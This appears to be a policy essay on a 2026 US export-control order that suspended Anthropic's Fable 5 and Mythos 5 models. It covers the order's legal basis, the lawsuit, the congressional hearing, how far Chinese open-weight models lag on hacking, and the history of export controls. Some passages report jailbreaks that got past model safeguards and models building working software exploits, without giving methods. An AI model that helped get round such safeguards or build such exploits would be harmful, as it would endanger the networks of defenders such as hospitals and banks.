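Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It was an "is informed" letter, like the one that had restricted Nvidia's H20 chip, but it covered far more people. Anthropic had to apply for a license before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," according to the Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement applied even to people in the United States, such as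 a student in Ohio on a visa and Anthropic's foreign engineers in California.

Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to a lawsuit described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, but the shutdown took longer. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had his computer send Fable 5 a greeting about every minute, and the answers stopped at 9:59 p.m.

Some Glasswing partners could still use an older model, Mythos Preview, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. This may be why some people thought Mythos 5 had stayed online.

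### How access returned

Lutnick partly relaxed the order on June 26. His second letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a license to more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. It did not cover Fable 5, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of institutions "at any time," as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported.

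On June 30 he lifted the requirement for both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on protocols for future models as well as Mythos and Fable, the two the order covered. Commerce can bring the restrictions back if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change.

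| From | Customers with access to Fable 5 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | General public | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| Night of June 12 | None | None |
| June 26 | None | Approved US institutions, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| July 1 | General public, worldwide | Approved US institutions; unclear for other partners |

Accounts of Mythos 5's return differ. Sobhan describes the organizations approved on June 26 as a small group of American cybersecurity firms, which is hard to reconcile with Semafor's list of more than 100 institutions. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) records only that Anthropic redeployed both models after the controls ended.

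Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the most precise account. By June 30 the company had restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations and was still working with the government to expand access to other Glasswing partners, American and foreign. The next day it announced that access to both models "is now restored," but didn't say whether that included those partners. The license requirement for Mythos 5 ended everywhere on June 30, but access returned more slowly. The government apparently still had a say in who received the model after it stopped requiring a license.

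### Two accounts of the danger

In his first letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not explain what those users might do with them.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes a fuller account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, which he associated with the "operability of a cyber weapon." He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He described the export control as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

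One official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. Semafor reported that officials also worried Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, including a South Korean telecommunications company.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the night of the shutdown, described the flaw as narrow. The company said it had seen the technique expose a few minor software vulnerabilities, all previously known, which other public models could also find. It said nobody had discovered a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic thought that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly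 all new releases.

Anthropic later published test results. In one case, Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every other model that Anthropic tested could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic nonetheless trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

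If these results are right, shutting off Fable 5 didn't deny foreign spies any capability that the Amazon report had demonstrated. But the results are Anthropic's own, and they cover only one technique, so they can't show what a more persistent attacker might have got out of Fable 5, which had Mythos 5's abilities behind its safeguards. The government's concern about Mythos 5 didn't depend on a jailbreak, because an unreliable partner could misuse that model without one. This may be why Lutnick could allow Mythos 5 back first, despite its weaker safeguards, once he had a list of organizations he trusted.

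It is less clear why only Anthropic received such a letter. The company was already in a bitter dispute with the administration. In February, after Anthropic sought to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, Trump told agencies to stop using its technology and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. A California judge struck down one such designation in August, but the D.C. Circuit upheld another in September. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted speculation that the government was singling the company out. However, Anthropic was not the only developer under pressure, since OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners in June at the government's request.

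### The provisions Lutnick cited

One of the two provisions Lutnick relied on was ECRA's clause on emerging and foundational technologies, which lets Commerce impose interim controls. The clause suits a new and possibly dangerous technology better than most of the EAR does, but it calls for interagency review and public comment. Commerce could argue that an interim control is meant to cover the period before the review and comment are finished. It would still have to explain how two commercial products became an "emerging technology" three days after their release.

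The other was section 744.22 of the EAR, which deals with military intelligence. It lets BIS require a license for any item subject to the EAR, whether or not it is on the control list, if there is an unacceptable risk of it reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela. In an article on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern some factual basis, but the firm found no precedent for applying the provision to every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

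The best defense of the order's breadth is that people can lie about their nationality online. A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account as a Canadian, so a ban limited to a few countries would be easy to evade. But the same officer could evade the broader order by pretending to be an American. The defense also doesn't explain why the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, whose citizenship the company could check.

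The models also had to be "subject to the EAR" for either provision to apply. Mayer Brown thought this was the first time Commerce had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Under ECRA, technology is information "necessary" for developing, producing or using something else, and Lutnick didn't say what that was.

Commerce could not easily have used its control list instead. The list's entry for model weights, 4E091, was unenforced but still in the regulations that June, and it didn't cover the use of a running model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also ruled out 4E091, but on the mistaken ground that BIS had rescinded it in 2025.

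The same essay suggested that Anthropic might avoid the EAR through the exclusion for published software. That argument seems weak, because Anthropic had let the public use Fable 5 without giving anyone a copy to pass on. Not having given out copies helps Anthropic much more in arguing that it had not exported anything.

### Whether a reply releases the model

If a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check a contract, the model runs on servers Anthropic controls, and the lawyer receives a few paragraphs of text. The weights, architecture and source code are not transferred. If the lawyer were instead a foreign national working in Chicago, Commerce would have to show a deemed export, which requires a "release" of technology or source code.

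The Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat such an exchange as a release of the model. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that potential access alone is not a release, because the technology has not been revealed. BIS's advice on cloud computing supported the same conclusion, and the Remote Access Security Act would be largely unnecessary if BIS already controlled remote use.

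The order had a stronger legal basis for restricting Anthropic's foreign staff. An engineer who can open the files containing the weights has access to the technology itself, and Rozenshtein thinks export controls apply most clearly to weights. But enforcing this part of the order could have prevented some of the researchers best able to repair the safeguards from working on them. In his second letter, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restrictions, so the first restrictions he lifted were among those with the strongest legal basis.

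The EAR's exclusion of object code from deemed exports also counts against Commerce. With a lot of effort, a skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from object code to something like the source code. Harvard Law Review argues that if this possibility doesn't make object code a release, the possibility of learning about a model from its answers shouldn't make those answers a release either. The comparison is limited because emailing object code to Toronto is still an ordinary export, but the lawyer in Toronto doesn't receive even the object code.

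Commerce's best reply would be that access to a model amounts to a gradual transfer of its technology if enough answers can reproduce much of what makes the model valuable. In a process called distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way.

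Distillation is a serious reason to restrict customers who send suspiciously large numbers of queries, but a poor reason to require a license for the Toronto lawyer's one question. It also produces a new model with its own weights, so even a successful copier has not received the original. Because any model that people can query can be distilled, applying this argument consistently would put every American chatbot under export control.

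### Whether the answers themselves are controlled

Another theory, that the export is the model's answer, avoids these difficulties. A user in Moscow who learns from Fable 5 how to make a controlled radar component has received information that an American engineer would need a license to send.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes the fullest case for this. It argues that the definition of technology depends on what the information is for, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote it. A private answer to one user isn't "published" just because anyone can use the model. A model can also combine scattered public facts into guidance that nobody has published. The company that runs the model would be the exporter, even if the user tricked the model, because civil liability for export violations doesn't require intent.

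The Law Reform Institute tested whether this could happen in practice, using models from four leading American developers. With help from a specialist in the State Department's weapons rules, it asked straightforward questions about several kinds of military equipment, without using jailbreaks. Every model produced information that would probably be controlled in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check whether the information was accurate, so the results do not show how useful it is.

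Companies would find it very hard to comply. Classifying technical information can take an expert hours, and whether it needs a license depends on the recipient's nationality, which the company usually doesn't know. The same paragraph might need no license for a Canadian in Canada and be prohibited for a Russian in Russia.

The theory is plausible for particular answers, but it doesn't fit what Lutnick did. He named two models and did not mention any category of output or any controlled item that the outputs would help someone make. Rozenshtein, writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter, thought Commerce would have to defend a blanket ban as a precaution by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, which was the fact in dispute.

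Even answers about hacking would often have been legal to export under the exemptions for security work that followed the 2015 intrusion-software proposal. A precaution against illegal answers would therefore have blocked a great many legal ones, including nearly all of Fable 5's answers to requests unrelated to security.

Sanctions law would not have solved the problem. Harvard Law Review notes that the Treasury Department already restricts some cloud services to Russia under IEEPA, which covers more kinds of transactions than the EAR. But IEEPA exempts "informational materials," which arguably include a model's answers.

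Commerce thus had good authority over Anthropic's model weights and a reasonable claim to control some of the models' answers. It had much less authority over ordinary use of the models, which was most of what the order stopped.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

On June 23, a customer challenged the order by suing the government in federal court in Washington. The customer, Legion LegalTech, is a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers. It was using Fable 5 to build its products and employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada.

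Legion argued that the order went beyond ECRA and IEEPA and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It said no existing export classification covered access to a model in the cloud. It asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek a temporary block on enforcement. In NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*, Legion calls the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential," because a young company that loses the best model for a few weeks may never catch up with its competitors.

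Anthropic did not join the suit. It thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly, which made sense because the company needed Lutnick's permission to sell its best products.

ECRA's exemption from ordinary court review would have been a serious obstacle for Legion. Legion would probably have had to show that Commerce had crossed a clear limit in the statute, the test that the Xinjiang textile company Changji failed in 2022. Legion had a better argument than Changji, because ECRA gives Commerce power over exports and transfers, and remote use of a model may not be either one. But a judge who found the word "export" ambiguous could still have ruled for the government.

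Sawicki (2026) reported on July 7, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims after Lutnick lifted the order. The suit therefore ended without a ruling on whether Commerce can treat access to a model as an export.

### What Congress asked

On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick 12 questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the emerging-technology clause's requirements for interagency review and public notice, and if not, what allowed it to skip them. They asked for the evidence for the military-intelligence risk and the criteria for lifting the order. They also asked whether other models, including ones anyone could download, had the same abilities,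 and whether Commerce had tested them all against the same standard. They requested a reply by June 26, which turned out to be the day of the partial exemption.

According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. He explained that "is informed" letters don't necessarily follow the same process as license applications. That fairly describes how BIS uses these letters under its end-use rules, but it doesn't answer the members' question, because Lutnick had also invoked a clause with its own interagency process.

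Kessler would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House before the letter went out. He said the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. According to Anthropic, researchers at that center had examined both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were extremely strong.

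Members of both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. The Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security," though he expected more rules on releasing advanced models.

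Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked what would happen if the next developer declined to come forward under Trump's voluntary arrangement. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models."

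## What the record predicts for controls on AI

The history of controls on machines, know-how and software supports at least three different arguments about AI.

One view is that governments can control hardware but not software. The National Research Council came close to this view in 1996, when it found encryption hardware easier to contain than software. A buyer who can't get an American chip needs another advanced factory to make one, and few exist. But if a developer anywhere publishes a program comparable to a restricted one, anyone can get it the same day. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) similarly argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the United States can't keep advanced AI models from its rivals. But they think the chip controls have failed too, so they accept only the claim about software.

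Another argument is that closely held model weights are different from 1990s encryption. Phil Karn could copy strong ciphers out of a book, but few companies can afford to train a leading model, so even an imperfect control might delay everyone else. BIS reasoned this way when it put weights on its list in January 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants democracies to keep as large an AI lead as possible, because a lead gives them "breathing room" to slow development. Qian quotes this in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and asks how large a lead would be enough. Nobody Qian spoke to in Washington had a clear answer.

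The last argument is that export law is the wrong tool for deciding whether a model is safe to release. Export law governs transfers to foreigners, but a model that helps people break into computer networks is as useful to a criminal in the United States as to one abroad. Hoefer (2026) argues in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that rules written for transfers of an identifiable item do not easily fit a model that runs continuously, though he accepts that some models will need serious restrictions. Graylin and Rosenwasser would keep American models open to the world and regulate them at home.

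A person can hold more than one of these views. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Amodei also endorsed mandatory testing before release, with government power to block unsafe models. The case for each view depends on how quickly rivals catch up, whether controls slow them down, and what the controls cost.

### How far open-weight models trail

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models. *Red Lines* (2026), a study of the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers of advanced systems. The lag between American and Chinese models shows roughly how long a secret American capability stays secret.

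The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures the gap by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimates a capability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, using this formula:

**Probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))**

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI then finds an earlier American model with about the same capability and counts the months between the two releases.

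CAISI (2026) estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. DeepSeek scored 800 on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so its odds on any given task were about 14 times as high. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested a gap of only two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it committed to its tests before seeing the results and some of its questions were not public.

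The gap is smaller in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives similar figures for that model, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. The US government estimated a lag of about four months for its successor, GLM-5.3, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

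| Open-weight model (2026) | What the evaluators tested | Comparable American model | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | Short hacking tasks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2, June | Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June | Hacking (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
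| GLM-5.2, June | Long simulated attacks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 months |

News reports can give a very different impression of America's lead in AI. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models in a test of front-end coding. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the leading models at hacking. In 41 tasks based on flaws in Chrome's code, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. By mid-September, Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth in one general ranking, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

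GLM-5.3, released in August, came much closer to Claude Mythos Preview, an American model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, against 56 for Mythos Preview. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded, in a joint investigation with the House's China committee, that the United States no longer had a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 still trailed the newest American models, though. The security firm Irregular found that it completed three of 13 simulated attacks, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 in a similar but not identical test.

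For someone defending a hospital's network, how soon anyone can download a model with a dangerous ability matters more than who leads in AI. In this case, such a model was available to download after about four months.

The government usually takes longer to write a control than open models took to catch up in 2026. The foreign availability assessments of the 1980s averaged 16 months, and the hacking-tool rule took more than eight years. If open models keep catching up at the 2026 pace, an ordinary rule written for one model will often take effect after a comparable model is free online. BIS could act in time only with letters, rules that take effect immediately, or a standing rule that already covers the next model, as its control-list entry for model weights was meant to do.

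However, officials can now check foreign availability much faster because they can download a rival model and test it, rather than guess as they did with personal computers in 1989. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that Commerce then held the results for months because its leaders couldn't decide what to do. The Kimi K3 results came out a week after the model did.

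### What defenders do with the time

A delay of a few months can be useful. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. This is the best evidence that delay helps, but it comes from the company that made the decision, and finding a vulnerability doesn't protect anyone until it is fixed. It also isn't evidence for export controls, because Anthropic restricted the model voluntarily and chose the recipients for their work on defense.

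When the delay ends, it ends for everyone. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time using simple techniques. Anthropic also had a smaller version of the model combine two known flaws into a working exploit. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of a person's attention, eight hours of the model's work and $20.40.

Older models can do harm too. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A lead over China's best model therefore doesn't protect organizations that are vulnerable to attacks that use weaker models.

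### Distillation and stolen weights

Distillation, or training on a rival model's answers, can shorten the gap. On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency said that Chinese developers had aggressively distilled American models, The Korea Times reported. The House Homeland Security Committee says the developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts, and attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted this way. Several leading Chinese labs deny relying on distillation in this way.

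Nobody has shown how much of the progress came from distillation. Z.ai says in its description of *GLM-5.3* that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training, the stage after the initial training on huge amounts of text. That doesn't rule out distillation, because developers can use another model's answers in post-training.

These accusations concern the use of a model's answers, not the copying of its weights, so a license requirement for exporting weights would not have stopped the activity. A nationality rule would have done little against people who already used false accounts. Developers can do more by detecting suspicious patterns of use. Theft of the weights would end a developer's lead immediately, so how long a control can preserve that lead also depends on the developer's security.

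### What the chip controls have done

Graylin and Rosenwasser see the chip controls as a warning because, they write, the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed after three years of tightening. On OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to different models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. They argue that the restrictions may have pushed China to build cheaper models and give them away.

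Customers choose models partly on price, and Chinese ones are cheap, so the traffic figures don't show that the controls failed to limit computing power. In UK AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices. But the House Homeland Security Committee says that state funds and subsidized computing help leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses, so their prices may not reflect their costs. The narrowing gap is better evidence for Graylin and Rosenwasser's view, but it doesn't show how narrow the gap would be if Chinese companies could buy any chip they wanted.

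Qian thinks the shortage is real. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't turn the extra power into computing without advanced chips and memory, and it remains far behind in both. Qian adds that the shortage leaves researchers at Chinese labs less free to try new ideas, which makes it harder for the labs to recruit.

Rented chips provide some recent evidence too. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited reports that Zhipu had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and that Asian data centers had spare capacity. The article suggests that the gap could grow to nine months if developers also prevent distillation. If accurate, the reports are more direct evidence than the size of the gap, because they connect a loss of chips to a delayed model. But a few weeks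 of reports aren't enough to tell whether the delay will last.

The evidence suggests that the controls have made computing power scarcer in China and slowed some work without stopping Chinese labs from producing strong models. It doesn't support a precise estimate of the delay. The controls also gave Beijing a reason to replace American chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that after Washington allowed H200 sales, the Chinese government discouraged its labs from buying the chips so that they would use domestic ones.

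### The $9.3 billion estimate

The best-known estimate of the cost of export controls comes from *Balancing the National Interest*, a National Academies report published in January 1987. The consultant William Finan prepared the estimate for the report. His *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls* put the direct, short-run cost in 1985 at $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs.

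| Component | Cost in 1985 (billions) |
|---|---|
| Lost exports to Western countries | $5.9 |
| Lost exports to communist countries | $1.4 |
| Companies' paperwork and compliance | $0.5 |
| Reduced research spending | $0.5 |
| Sales that the government refused to license | $0.5 |
| Lost profits | $0.5 |

Finan based the largest component on one industry, analytic instruments. Trade data showing how exports changed when the United States loosened and then tightened its licensing suggested that controls reduced sales by 7–12%. He took 10% as the loss on individually licensed exports to CoCom countries and adjusted it for other Western countries using scores from interviews and his own analysis. He assumed half that rate for exports under bulk licenses and a tenth of it for exports that needed no application. His estimated losses for the three groups were $3.8 billion, $1.5 billion and $0.6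 billion, respectively.

Finan called this an order-of-magnitude estimate and thought it was probably too low, because it left out long-term damage and sales by foreign firms that used American parts. However, the total counts some money twice. For example, the profit on a lost export is already part of the lost sale.

Defense officials rejected the report. Richard Perle, whose Pentagon office oversaw the controls, denounced it and its authors, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*. His colleague Stephen Bryen said weaker controls would hand American technology to the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Curbs Backed* (1987). Bryen's argument was about the benefits of the controls, which Finan hadn't tried to value in dollars. The Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest*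 cites a 1985 Pentagon estimate that Soviet use of Western technology cost Western defense budgets $20–50 billion a year. But this estimate covers technology the Soviet Union obtained despite the controls, so it doesn't show how much the controls saved.

Economists object, more convincingly, that a company that loses a $10 million order can often use its workers and machines to make something else, so the country loses much less than $10 million. The Congressional Research Service (2000) explained that the true cost is usually a fraction of lost sales, and gave a range of $500 million to $14 billion a year for the losses it could estimate this way. Finan instead doubled lost exports, to allow for the spending they would have supported, and estimated the effect on the whole economy at $17.1 billion.

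The clearest figures on the chip controls cover particular products. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for the H20 in 2025. US exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. The controls can't explain all of that fall, because nearly two-thirds of it came in 2022 and the main restrictions on this equipment began only that October. The export figures also leave out sales through other countries. None of these numbers is comparable with Finan's, because Finan tried to cover a whole year's controls across all manufacturing.

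In Finan's breakdown, more than 60% of the cost came from sales to Western countries, mostly of goods of low or medium military importance that customers could buy elsewhere. The security benefit came mainly from controlling the most sensitive goods. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reports that the National Academies panel repeatedly heard in Europe that companies were switching to non-American sources. Satellite buyers did the same after 1999. After the June 2026 order cut off foreign users, the Japanese lab Sakana promoted a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls," as Graylin and Rosenwasser note.

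The record suggests that AI controls that also burden friendly countries will cost the most relative to the security they provide. The comparison is limited, though, because the Soviet bloc bought few American goods in 1985, while China is a large market for AI chips. Sales that the government means to block therefore make up a larger part of the cost today.

### Chips, weights, code and access compared

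The same five questions get quite different answers for the four things the government has tried or might try to control.

| | Chips | Closely held weights | Source code | Access to a running model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many suppliers? | A few designers and very few advanced factories | A few American companies at the frontier, with several Chinese developers behind them | Anyone who can program | The developer and its cloud partners |
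| How easily copied? | Only with an advanced factory | Very easily, once someone has the file | Very easily | Users get no copy, but distillation can reproduce some abilities |
| How visible in transit? | Boxes, labels and customs forms | The owner may notice a very large transfer | Hardly at all | The provider sees every request but may not know who sent it |
| How soon matched? | China is still far behind | About four to eight months in 2026 tests | Often already public | When a comparable open model appears |
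| How measurable? | Well, by computing power and memory | Poorly by training operations, better by testing the finished model | Poorly | Requests are easy to count; dangerous answers are hard to recognize |

Chips most resemble the supercomputers of the 1980s, which came mainly from the United States and Japan. Controls on those worked until ordinary computers caught up. Advanced chips still meet the Stanford studies' requirement that governments be able to control the item, because so few factories can make them. The comparison is imperfect because a Chinese company can use thousands of chips in another country without importing any. BIS will probably have to keep revising its chip thresholds, as it did for computers, and monitor rentals as well as shipments. The argument for controlling hardware is persuasive only as a claim that controls cause delay. *Export Controls Industrial Policy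 in Reverse*, written while CoCom still existed, already called attempts to stop the spread of such products "increasingly futile."

Closely held weights are more like the jet-engine know-how that worried the Bucy task force than like 1990s encryption, because few organizations have them and developing them is expensive. But a country that received engine designs still needed factories and years of practice, whereas anyone with enough chips can run a model on the day they get its weights. Rivals also match a model much sooner than they could match a jet engine. It would be fairly easy to require a handful of American companies to get a license for private transfers of weights, since they seldom want to give their weights away. But the requirement would protect each model for perhaps a year at most, and it could not restrict GLM-5.3, which a Chinese company trained and published.

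The number of training operations is also a poor guide to which model weights need export controls. Z.ai wrote that GLM-5.3's hacking ability developed faster than it had expected during post-training. Officials would have had to test the model to learn this, since counting operations would not have revealed it.

Source code for AI most resembles the encryption programs of the 1990s. Developers all over the world share it, and Americans who publish it have a constitutional argument against controls. The case for controlling it is even weaker than it was for encryption, mainly because Bernstein's readers needed only an ordinary computer to try his program, while code for training a large model is of little use without thousands of chips and a great deal of data. A control on published code would revive the disputes of the 1990s and deny rivals only the part of AI development they can most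 easily replace.

Access to a running model has no close precedent. The nearest is probably the large computers sold to communist countries, which the sellers' own staff had to monitor. An AI company can also monitor its customers, though it has far more of them. It can cut them off at once, which makes access the easiest of the four to withdraw. Access is also the hardest to describe as an export, because the company keeps both the machine and the model.

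The argument that export law is the wrong tool is strongest for controls on access, but its weakness is that Congress has not given officials a better one. Trump's June 2026 order made testing before release voluntary, so an official who believed a model was dangerous could rely only on persuasion or on export law, which was written for other purposes.

A domestic law would still need a test for deciding which models to restrict, and Hoefer describes two. Under the first, which is close to the old foreign availability rule, officials could restrict a model only if it gives an adversary something unavailable elsewhere. Under the second, they could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, whatever else is available. The first test avoids pointless controls, but officials may wait too long for proof, and Hoefer points out that "you can't un-export a capability." The second allows faster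 action but could cover nearly every advanced model.

Hoefer expects agencies to drift toward the broader test because it is easier to apply, and the record supports him. Officials kept controls on wire bonders and encryption despite foreign competitors. CAISI's evaluations now give officials much better evidence of what rivals have. But when Hoefer wrote in June 2026, the government had not published a standard for which evaluation results should lead to which restrictions.
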